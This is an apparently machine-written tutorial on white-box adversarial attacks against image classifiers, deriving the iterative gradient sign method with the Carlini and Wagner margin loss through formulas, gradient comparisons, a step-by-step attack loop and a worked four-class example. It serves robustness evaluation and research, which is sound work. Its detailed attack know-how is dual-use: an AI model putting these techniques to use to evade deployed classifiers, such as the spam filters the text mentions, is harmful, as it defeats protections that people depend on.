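# Iterative Gradient Sign Attacks with the Carlini and Wagner Logit Loss

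## White-box adversarial examples, logits and loss functions

The iterative gradient sign method with the Carlini and Wagner loss makes adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier mislabels even though they look almost the same as images it labels correctly. An attacker who knows the classifier's inner workings changes every pixel slightly, up or down, then recalculates the best directions from the new image and repeats. The original method calculates these directions from the loss used to train the network, which depends on its output probabilities, while this version uses the difference between two of the logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities. The iterative method and the Carlini and Wagner loss both date from 2016, and researchers use them mainly to test how robust a classifier is.

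### Adversarial examples and white-box access

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to a varied set of photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. In their tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible to a person, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes more than fifteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

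A definition of an adversarial example has to limit how much the image can change, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the picture for another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common definition, in which an altered image x' is an adversarial example if it is within a small distance ε (epsilon) of a natural image x and the classifier gets it wrong. The definition assumes that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows.

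In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and trained weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. White-box access matters here because it lets the attacker compute gradients. For any number the network computes, the gradient lists how much that number would rise or fall if each pixel on its own became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes the gradient in a single backward pass.

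Few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, still call the white-box assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker without the weights can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the target.

### What an attack can prove

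Defenders run these attacks on their own models. Some expect real adversaries, such as spammers who want an image to slip past a filter. Others want a worst-case test, which random testing cannot provide because it doesn't search for failures as an attack does. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. The scale of testing has grown, and *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes a white-box evaluation of ImageNet classifiers on a dataset of a million images.

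A successful attack puts an upper bound on a classifier's robustness. If an attack fools the classifier with a change of size 0.05, then the smallest change that fools it on that image is at most 0.05, regardless of the attack's quality. A failed attack gives no bound in either direction, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example or there may be none within the allowed change size. Accuracy under attack on a test set is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

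An attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a digit classifier for which two attacks gave upper bounds that differed by over 22%. A starker case appears in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), where the experimenters gave a standard attack a budget so large that it could set every pixel to any value and so replace the whole picture. Guided by the usual training loss, the attack still failed to bring one network's accuracy down to zero, even after extensive tuning. Adversarial examples had to exist at that budget, so the experimenters changed the loss.

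Such failures have misled many defenders. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defences relied on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) identifies 13 more defences with overestimated robustness, all published after guidelines for avoiding the mistake had appeared. One frequent cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a version of the defence that is certain to have adversarial examples. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure on the real defence is not evidence of robustness. Without a mathematical proof, though, the only evidence a defender can get is the repeated failure of strong and varied attacks.

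### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with three classes, say cat, dog and fox, first computes three raw scores. These are the logits, written Z_i(x) for class i and image x. They can be any real numbers, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(Z_i) / (sum over all classes j of exp(Z_j)).

Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

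Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to a chosen class. The loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41, if the picture shows a cat, and −log 0.090, or about 2.41, if it shows a fox. Training changes the weights to lower the loss for the true class, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

Two operations on the logits matter for everything that follows:

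| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy for cat |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 |
| 12, 11, 10 (10 added) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 (doubled) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.14 |
| 20, 10, 0 (times ten) | 0.99995, 0.00005, about 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |

Adding a constant a to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(a), which cancels in the fraction. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of two probabilities is p_i / p_j = exp(Z_i − Z_j). Multiplying the logits by k multiplies these differences by k, which raises each ratio to the power k. Cat is 2.7 times as probable as dog in the first row, 7.4 times in the third and about 22,000 times in the last. Dividing the logits evens the probabilities out, and defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, does this during training.

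The answer is "cat" in all four rows, but in the last one cross-entropy is so close to zero that a moderate change in the logits barely changes it. If the dog logit rises from 10 to 11, the loss goes from about 0.00005 to 0.00012, while the gap between the cat and dog logits shrinks from 10 to 9. Carlini and Wagner's loss, also known as the margin loss, measures this kind of gap.

### Targets and distances

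An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen beforehand. The difference is large when many classes are similar. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The choice of target affects the size of the change, so Carlini and Wagner report results for random, easiest and hardest targets.

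Norms measure how much an attacker changes an image. Suppose a grey image has two pixels, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the attacker moves it from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.53, 0.16), a change of +0.03 and −0.04. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel, ignoring its sign, here 0.04. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², here 0.05.

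Attacks can rank differently under the L∞ and L2 norms. Changing two pixels by 0.04 each, instead of one, leaves the L∞ norm at 0.04 but raises the L2 norm from 0.04 to about 0.057. In a digit image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Gradient sign attacks change nearly all pixels by equal amounts, so they suit the L∞ norm but look inefficient under L2. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

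### The smallest change, or success within a budget

The strength of an attack can mean two things. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε in advance, increases the loss as much as it can within that limit, and then checks whether the label has changed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks by this difference. The gradient sign methods fall in the fixed-budget group, and Carlini and Wagner's own attack falls in the minimum-distortion group.

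Comparing the success rates of two attacks at a single budget can hide a difference in the distortion they need. If one attack fools a classifier with an L∞ change of 0.021 and another needs 0.029, both succeed at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and their success rates are equal. At a budget of 0.025, only the first succeeds.

Average distortion can also mislead, because it usually covers only successful attacks. In one of Carlini and Wagner's comparisons, with the hardest targets, one loss had a mean L2 distortion of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, while another had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them.

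Experimenters can also use a fixed-budget attack to estimate the minimum distortion by running it repeatedly at different budgets. Cinà and colleagues start an L∞ attack at a budget of 1/255, double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success until they have a lower and an upper limit, and then narrow the interval by binary search, for a total of ten runs. The simple gradient sign methods did well with this search. On a score where 100% means matching the best result of all tested attacks on every image, one implementation of the basic iterative method reached 95.1% against classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The leading attack reached 98.5%.

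Many evaluations report both accuracy under attack and the size of the distortion. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) plots accuracy under gradient sign attacks over a range of budgets, up to 0.4 for handwritten digits and 0.067 for colour photographs, and gives a mean L2 distortion for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

### Two lines of attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced gradient sign attacks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method makes one such shift, using the gradient of the training loss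 in place of the weights. With ε at 0.25, it raised a maxout digit classifier's error rate to 89.4%. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single shift with many small ones, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, their basic iterative method caused more misclassifications than the single shift when ε was below 48 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. This method is also called BIM or I-FGSM, or projected gradient descent (PGD) when it starts from a random point within ε of the original image.

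Attacks by optimisation are slightly older. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that produces a given label. A network's label jumps from one class to another and so has no useful gradient, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss for the wanted label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and searched over the weight to find the smallest change that still worked. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, but the method is slow. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach in 2016 and examined its parts. They compared seven losses and found that the difference of two logits worked best.

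### A loss and a procedure

Each of these attacks consists of a loss, which assigns a number to every image, and a procedure for following the gradient of that number. Either can be changed without changing the other. Carlini and Wagner varied the loss under one solver. They also tried three solvers (plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, a faster method), which gave solutions of identical quality at different speeds.

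| Attack | Aim | Loss | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | smallest L2 change | commonly cross-entropy | L-BFGS |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | success within an L∞ budget | training loss | one sign step |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | success within an L∞ budget | cross-entropy | repeated sign steps |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | smallest change | difference of two logits | mostly Adam |
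| The combination | success within an L∞ budget | difference of two logits | repeated sign steps |

Later work treats the loss and other parts of the attack as adjustable settings. *HO-FMN* (2024) rewrites an existing minimum-distortion attack so that the user can choose the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) studies attackers who tamper with the outputs that several models send to a shared aggregator. It names cross-entropy and the Carlini and Wagner loss as the two natural choices for PGD, and uses the second in its experiments on the grounds that it produces stronger attacks by concentrating on the two most likely classes.

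## The Carlini and Wagner loss and its gradient

The label has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner looked for a loss to use in its place. For a target class t, they wanted a function f of the altered image x' that is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns x' to class t. An attacker can then lower f until it reaches zero and know that the attack has worked.

With more than two classes, no threshold on the cross-entropy loss separates success from failure. A class with probability 0.40 is the top prediction if two others have 0.30 each, while a class with probability 0.45 is not if another has 0.55. Yet the cross-entropy is higher in the first case (0.92) than in the second (0.80). A difference between two class scores avoids this problem because its sign shows which class has the higher score.

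### The seven candidate functions

The published 2017 version of the paper lists seven candidates for f. Some use (a)^+, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Others use softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)), a smooth curve with a similar shape, which equals log 2 when a is zero. The values in the table are for the picture from the previous section, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and with fox as the target. Each "max" runs over all classes except t.

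| Candidate | Formula as published | Value here | At most zero exactly when the target wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −(cross-entropy for t) + 1 | −1.41 | no, the sign is reversed |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | undefined | no |
| f2 | (max p_i − p_t)^+ | 0.58 | yes |
| f3 | softplus(max p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 0.33 | yes |
| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)^+ | 0.41 | no, the target can win with less than 0.5 |
| f6 | (max Z_i − Z_t)^+ | 2 | yes |
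| f7 | softplus(max Z_i − Z_t) − log 2 | 1.43 | yes |

The published formulas for f1 and f5, which both use the logarithm of a probability, contain errors. f1 is already negative for a picture that the network labels a cat, and minimising it would make fox even less probable. Reversing its sign gives −log p_t − 1, which is at most zero when p_t is at least 0.37. In f5, the quantity inside the logarithm is never positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The intended formula may have been −log(2p_t), which is at most zero when p_t is at least 0.5. Both corrected formulas are usable attack losses, but neither meets the requirement exactly, for the same reason that cross-entropy doesn't.

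The repaired versions of f1 and f5 differ only by a constant, so they have identical gradients, yet Carlini and Wagner measured clearly different distortions for f1 and f5. The first version of the paper, from 2016, may explain the difference. Its list was untargeted and used the true class s, with f1 = log p_s + 1 and f5 = −log(2 − 2p_s), which have very different gradients. The errors probably entered when Carlini and Wagner rewrote the list for a target class. Implementing f1 or f5 from the published equations is therefore unlikely to reproduce the published results.

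Carlini later turned the equations into a test for language models, *find bug in paper*, which asks the model to name the equations that break the requirement. The answer key lists f1, f3, f4, f5 and f7, but it seems to be wrong about f3 and f7, since softplus(a) ≤ log 2 exactly when a ≤ 0.

The candidates f2, f3 and f4 use probabilities directly, while f6 and f7 use logits. The softmax keeps the classes in order, so f2 and f6 are zero on the same images. On other images, their slopes can be very different. For example, if the logits are 20, 10 and 0 and the target class, dog, has the logit of 10, raising the dog logit by 1 lowers f6 by 1 but f2 by only about 0.00016.

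Carlini and Wagner included the operation (a)^+ so that moving farther from the original image does not lower the loss once the label has changed. Softplus has no such cut-off, so it keeps decreasing slowly after that point.

### The loss in its targeted and untargeted forms

Carlini and Wagner chose f6 and added a parameter κ (kappa), the confidence parameter. The targeted form, which the attacker minimises, is

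f(x') = max( max over i≠t of Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ ).

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it shows how far the target is behind, which is 2 for the cat picture with fox as the target. The difference is zero when the target ties with the highest other class and negative when the target is ahead. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ.

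In the untargeted form, the true class y takes the place of the target and the difference changes sign:

f(x') = max( Z_y(x') − max over i≠y of Z_i(x'), −κ ).

The attacker minimises this loss too. For the cat picture it starts at 1, cat's lead over dog, and the attack succeeds once any other class overtakes cat. The loss starts at or below zero for an image that the network already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner preferred targeted attacks in their experiments partly for this reason, since an untargeted attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy succeeds on a fifth of the images without changing them.

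The code in *l2 attack* contains both forms, but adds κ inside the maximum and sets the floor at zero. The targeted loss is max(0, other − real + κ) and the untargeted loss is max(0, real − other + κ), where "real" is the logit of the chosen class and "other" is the highest of the remaining logits. These losses are the ones above plus κ, so their gradients are the same. A reader comparing loss values from two programs needs to know which version each uses.

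Without the floor, the loss separates correct answers from errors at zero, which meets the opening requirement. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves this for the untargeted form with its sign reversed, which is the highest other logit minus the true logit. This version is negative for every correct answer and zero or positive for every error, with ties counted as errors. It can fall without limit as the true logit's lead over the others grows.

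### The confidence parameter

When κ is zero, the loss stops falling once the target class's logit equals the largest other logit. When κ is 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5, which makes the target at least exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as any other class. In a ten-class problem, the target's probability is then at least 0.94.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their own comparisons because they wanted the smallest change that works. This can leave the image so close to the decision boundary that rounding each pixel to one of the 256 levels used in image files undoes the attack. They repaired such images by adjusting single pixels after rounding. A small positive κ provides a margin against rounding error.

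κ is measured in logits, so copying its value from one network to another may make the requirement much weaker or stronger than intended. If one network's logits are ten times as large as another's for the same images, a lead of 5 is a tenth as large relative to the first network's usual gaps between logits, and so is easier to reach.

Once the difference between the logits passes −κ, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. This is useful in Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which also minimises the distance from the original image, because the optimiser then works only on reducing that distance. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the benefit of the margin loss over cross-entropy. A gradient sign attack has no distance term, so beyond −κ it has no gradient to determine the direction of its next step.

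The flat region is also useful when an attack has several goals. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that write captions for photographs. Such a network chooses each word by comparing logits, so they summed one targeted margin term for each word of the target caption. When a word leads by more than the confidence level, which they usually set to 1, its term stops contributing to the gradient and the optimiser works on the remaining words. The attack produced the randomly assigned target caption for 95.8% of the images. A loss based on the caption's log-probability gave similar results, so the flat region doesn't seem to have been decisive.

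### The gradients side by side

Both cross-entropy and the margin loss depend on the image only through its logits, so the gradient of each is a weighted sum of the ∇Z_i, where ∇Z_i is the gradient of logit i. The two gradients differ only in their weights.

Cross-entropy for the true class y is

L = −log p_y = −Z_y + log( sum over j of exp(Z_j) ).

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives each ∇Z_j the weight exp(Z_j) divided by the whole sum, which is p_j. The gradient is therefore

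∇L = (sum over j of p_j ∇Z_j) − ∇Z_y.

The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇Z_y equals the sum over j of p_j ∇Z_y. Subtracting term by term cancels the term for y and leaves

∇L = sum over i≠y of p_i (∇Z_i − ∇Z_y).

An untargeted attacker moves up this gradient, which raises the logits of the wrong classes relative to the true one. For a targeted attack, the same calculation with t replacing y gives the sum over i≠t of p_i (∇Z_i − ∇Z_t), and the attacker moves down this gradient. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the same targeted expression one layer earlier, with the last layer's weights in place of the logit gradients.

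If r is the runner-up class, the gradient of the margin loss is ∇Z_y − ∇Z_r for an untargeted attack and ∇Z_r − ∇Z_t for a targeted one, as long as the loss is above its floor. The table shows which way each attack moves the image.

| Attack and loss | Direction of movement | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | sum over i≠y of p_i (∇Z_i − ∇Z_y) | 1 − p_y |
| Untargeted margin loss | ∇Z_r − ∇Z_y | 1 |
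| Targeted cross-entropy | sum over i≠t of p_i (∇Z_t − ∇Z_i) | 1 − p_t |
| Targeted margin loss | ∇Z_t − ∇Z_r | 1 |

With only two classes, each sum has a single term, so the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss point in the same direction and differ only in length. A sign attack ignores length, so the two losses produce identical steps unless the margin loss has reached its floor or rounding has reduced the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

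### Averaging over many classes

With more classes, cross-entropy takes an average over all of them. *MMA Training* (2018), which presents a method for training robust networks, describes a loss between cross-entropy and the Carlini and Wagner loss. It replaces the highest wrong logit with a smooth approximation of the maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Z_i) over all wrong classes. For wrong logits of 1 and 0, this gives 1.31 instead of 1. The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy equals the gradient of this soft margin multiplied by 1 − p_y, a factor that has no effect on a sign step. Apart from that factor, cross-entropy is a margin loss that weights every wrong class in proportion to its probability.

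How much this differs from using only the runner-up depends on the logits. In the cat picture, dog receives 73% of the weight and fox 27%. If all the logits are ten times as large, dog receives 99.995%, and the gradients of the two losses point in practically the same direction. Having more classes increases the difference. If a network with a thousand classes gives the runner-up a logit 3 higher than each of the 998 remaining wrong classes, the runner-up is about 20 times as probable as each of them but receives only 2% of the total weight. It would need a lead of about 6.9 to receive half.

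This can change a sign step. Suppose the cat picture has two pixels and the attack is untargeted. Brightening either pixel raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit at a rate of 10, so ∇Z_dog − ∇Z_cat is (10, 10). For fox, let the difference be (−10, −30). Cross-entropy multiplies these differences by the probabilities 0.245 and 0.090 and adds the results, which gives about (1.55, −0.25). A sign step then brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount, which leaves the gap between the cat and dog logits unchanged. With the margin loss, the step brightens both pixels and narrows the gap.

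The average is sometimes better. If the difference for fox is (10, −40) instead, cross-entropy again brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Assuming the logits are linear in the pixels, the image is classified as fox once both pixels have changed by 0.04. The margin loss moves the image toward dog, the runner-up, which requires a change of 0.05. The runner-up has the highest logit among the wrong classes, but another class may require a smaller pixel change because its logit responds more strongly to the pixels.

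The margin loss also has a kink wherever two classes tie for runner-up, where its gradient switches abruptly from one class's logit to the other's. *MMA Training* reports that these jumps made the gradients unstable and caused large fluctuations. It also objects that the loss ignores information in the other logits, and it uses cross-entropy for training for both reasons. The paper is concerned with updating a network's weights. The jumps may be less troublesome for an attacker who changes one image, although the loss has the same kink in both cases.

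### Confidence and the size of the gradient

The total weights in the table also show why confidence affects the two forms of cross-entropy differently. In an untargeted attack the weight is 1 − p_y, which is 0.335 for the cat picture and about 0.00005 for the confident network with logits of 20, 10 and 0. The gradient is therefore smallest at the start, on the images where the network is most certain. In a targeted attack the weight is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start, when the target is improbable, and shrinks only as the target becomes more probable.

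Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, divide a targeted attack with cross-entropy into stages according to the network's confidence. While some class r other than the target t has a probability of at least 0.9, the gradient is approximately ∇Z_r − ∇Z_t, which is also the gradient of the margin loss. Once no class reaches 0.9, the gradient is a weighted sum over the classes, with weights that total less than 1. When the target itself passes 0.9, the gradient approaches zero, although the formula above still leaves a total weight of 0.1 when p_t is exactly 0.9.

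The first steps of a targeted attack on a confidently classified image should therefore be much the same with either loss. Differences can develop later, when several classes have appreciable probabilities or when the attacker wants the target to win by a wide margin. *Logit Margin Matters* focuses on the second case. With cross-entropy, the gap between the target's logit and the others grows quickly at first and then levels off, because the probabilities of the other classes soon approach zero. With the margin loss, the gradient with respect to the logits stays the same size until the gap reaches κ, then drops to zero.

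These facts also cast doubt on Carlini and Wagner's explanation for the poor results of f1. They wrote that its gradient is tiny around the original image, averaging about a millionth there, compared with a half at the nearest adversarial example. Targeted cross-entropy instead has its largest weight at the start. The explanation does fit log p_s + 1, the f1 of the 2016 version, whose total weight is 1 − p_s. Their results for f1 are therefore probably not a fair test of targeted cross-entropy and are more informative about untargeted cross-entropy.

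A sign attack takes a step of the same size whether the gradient is a half or a millionth, so a small gradient is harmless unless the computer rounds it to zero. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a softmax output of exactly 1 gives a zero gradient, and that the usual remedy is to calculate the gradient from the logits.

That remedy needs a network whose output depends on one set of logits. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* also examines networks with random weights, which combine the outputs of many samples. Applying the Carlini and Wagner loss to the averaged logits improved a one-step attack on one such network, an infinite mixture model. It did not help against a Bayesian neural network, whose output is by definition a probability, and using averaged logits distorted that network's gradient.

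### Names for the loss

This loss has no settled name. The 2019 review and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* call it the margin loss, *MMA Training* calls it the logit margin loss, and Chen and colleagues call their version the logits loss. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* treats "CW loss" and "logit margin loss" as separate losses and finds that they perform similarly.

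"Logit loss" is the name most likely to mislead, because it refers to two different losses. Some authors use it for Carlini and Wagner's difference of two logits. Ozbulak and colleagues call that difference the "multi-target logit loss" and use "logit loss" for a loss that only raises the target's own logit. This single-logit loss has the gradient −∇Z_t and doesn't depend on the other classes' logits. If a change to the image adds 5 to every logit, the single-logit loss improves by 5, although the difference of two logits and every probability stay the same.

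Ozbulak and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes faster progress than the single-logit loss at the start of an attack, because it lowers the current class's logit while raising the target's. They give this as one reason why Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow. But the margin loss also lowers the current class's logit, and its gradient at that stage matches the one they derive for cross-entropy. In their own experiments, the margin loss was not much slower than the others.

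## Running the iterative gradient sign method with this loss

The gradient of the margin loss has one number for each pixel, and the iterative gradient sign method uses only the sign of each number.

### Why the step uses the sign

Suppose the attacker has reached an image x' and wants to lower a loss ℓ by adding a small change d, with no pixel changing by more than the step size α (alpha). If g is the gradient of ℓ at x', the new loss is approximately

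ℓ(x' + d) ≈ ℓ(x') + g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + ... + g_n d_n.

Each pixel appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose each change separately. If g_j is positive, darkening pixel j by the full α lowers the loss most. If g_j is negative, brightening it by α does. The best step is therefore

d = −α · sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or, if the entry is zero, 0. This step lowers the approximate loss by α times the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

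The method uses the sign of the gradient because the attack limits how much each pixel can change. If the attacker limited the L2 length of the step instead, the best step would be proportional to the gradient. With a gradient of (3, −0.01), that step would barely change the second pixel, while the sign step changes both pixels by α. Changing the second pixel by α doesn't increase the step's L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel.

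Goodfellow and colleagues derived the step this way for the training loss. They noted that it is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, but that with more classes a single change usually cannot align with the weights of every class. The margin loss compares only two classes at a time. In a linear classifier, the difference between two logits is linear in the pixels, so the sign step is the best possible change for that pair for any α. In a deep network, the linear approximation is good only close to x', so the attacker takes many small steps.

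Sign steps also make the step size simpler to set, which is why Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose them in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A step size of 0.01 changes a pixel by 0.01 on any network, whereas a step proportional to the gradient could be very large on one network and negligible on another.

### The full loop

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a confidence parameter κ and a maximum number of steps. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

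1. **Start.** Set x' to the original image x, or add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel of x and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. **Compute the logits** Z_i(x') for all classes.
3. **Pick the runner-up class r**, which has the highest logit apart from the true class y (untargeted) or the target class t (targeted).
4. **Compute the margin loss**, which is max(Z_y − Z_r, −κ) for an untargeted attack and max(Z_r − Z_t, −κ) for a targeted one.
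5. **Backpropagate** the loss to the pixels to obtain the gradient g.
6. **Step.** Replace x' with x' − α · sign(g).
7. **Project.** Clip every pixel to the budget and to the valid range.
8. **Test.** Run the network on the new x'. Stop if it gives a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label t. Otherwise return to step 3 with the new logits, unless the steps are used up.

An attacker who wants a lead of κ as well as a changed label has to include that lead in the stopping test. When κ is zero, the test is almost redundant, because the gradient becomes zero and the image stops changing as soon as another class overtakes the true one. Cross-entropy isn't clipped like this, so without the test, the attack keeps taking steps after the label has changed.

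Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, drop the floor from the loss when κ is zero, because the true class always has the highest logit on a correctly classified image. This is right for a single step, but in a loop the image eventually crosses the decision boundary, and a program with neither the floor nor a stopping test will then keep adding distortion.

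### Keeping the image within the budget

The projection in step 7 clips pixel j to the range from max(0, x_j − ε) to min(1, x_j + ε), where x_j is its original value. With a budget ε of 0.03, a pixel that started at 0.50 must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, and one that started at 0.98 must stay between 0.95 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues use the same rule on the 0-to-255 scale. Applying the budget and the valid range in either order gives the same result.

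The formula that Carlini and Wagner printed for the method in 2016 is different. It starts from x'_0 = 0 and continues with

x'_i = x'_{i−1} − clip_ε( α · sign(∇loss(x'_{i−1})) ).

The formula as written clips each step but doesn't limit the total change. A step of 0.01 is within a budget of 0.03, so the clipping does nothing, and ten steps can move a pixel by 0.1. The formula also starts x' at zero, which is wrong if x' is an image, because the attack then begins from a black picture. If x' is the change to the image, zero is the right start, but the gradient has to be computed at x + x'. The sentence introducing the formula correctly describes clipping the result, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

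Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping the image works poorly with solvers that have a complicated update, such as those with momentum, because it unexpectedly changes the input to the next step. The plain sign method doesn't have this problem because it carries only the image from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner also considered putting the clipping inside the loss. The derivative is then zero for a pixel far beyond its limit, so the attack cannot bring the pixel back even if that would help. Clipping the image after every step prevents this by keeping each pixel within its limits.

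Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack has no fixed budget. They first tried adding the L∞ norm to the loss, but the norm penalises only the largest pixel change, and gradient descent oscillated between two pixels as each in turn became the most changed. They therefore penalised every change above a threshold and reduced the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it. Projection avoids the oscillation more simply because it limits the changes to all pixels at once.

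### What the sign discards

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic, multiplying the loss by any positive constant leaves every step unchanged. Adding a constant also changes nothing, because its gradient is zero.

Carlini and Wagner's original attack depends heavily on such a constant, c, which weights the loss against the distance, and they had to search for a suitable value for every image. In a sign attack, c would make no difference, and the budget ε limits the change instead.

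The same reasoning applies if all of a network's logits are multiplied by 100. The margin loss is also multiplied by 100, the runner-up class stays the same, and with κ at zero the attack takes exactly the same steps. With cross-entropy the steps can change, because the scaling changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient.

The exception is a gradient of zero, which gives no step. This happens when the loss is at its floor or when the gradient rounds to zero. Rounding may affect only some pixels, and those pixels then stay the same while the others change. With the same start, step size, budget and stopping rule, two losses can therefore produce different images only if their gradients have different signs at some pixel, or if one gradient is zero where the other isn't.

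### A worked example with four classes

Consider a linear classifier with two pixels and four classes. The picture shows a cat, both pixels start at 0.50, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Class | Probability | Cat's lead in logits | Gradient of the class's logit minus cat's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true) | 0.40 | – | – |
| Dog | 0.24 | 0.511 | (1, 1) |
| Fox | 0.18 | 0.799 | (−1, 0.5) |
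| Wolf | 0.18 | 0.799 | (−1, −0.5) |

Each lead is the log of a probability ratio. Cat's lead over dog is log(0.40/0.24), or 0.511. The last column shows how brightening each pixel changes the other logits relative to cat's. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the dog logit by 0.1 and lowers the fox and wolf logits by 0.1, all relative to cat's.

The attack is untargeted, with κ = 0, a step size of 0.1 and a budget of at least 0.3. Dog is the class with the second-highest logit, so the attack steps in the direction sign(1, 1), which brightens both pixels by 0.1. Each pixel adds 0.1 to the dog logit, and the gap between the cat and dog logits shrinks by 0.2.

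| Step | Pixels | Lead over dog | Lead over fox | Lead over wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.311 | 0.849 | 0.949 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.111 | 0.899 | 1.099 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.80) | −0.089 | 0.949 | 1.249 |

After three steps the classifier labels the picture "dog". The attack has also moved the picture away from fox and wolf, but this doesn't matter because the attack needs only one wrong class. With cross-entropy, which averages over all three wrong classes, the first step on this picture is different.

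The third step overshot the boundary, so each pixel has changed by 0.3, which is more than necessary. With a budget of 0.25, the projection cuts the third step short at (0.75, 0.75), where cat still leads by 0.011. With a budget of 0.26, dog wins by 0.009. Searching between these values gives a minimum budget of about 0.255. This is the initial lead of 0.511 divided by 2, because the lead shrinks by twice the amount that both pixels change.

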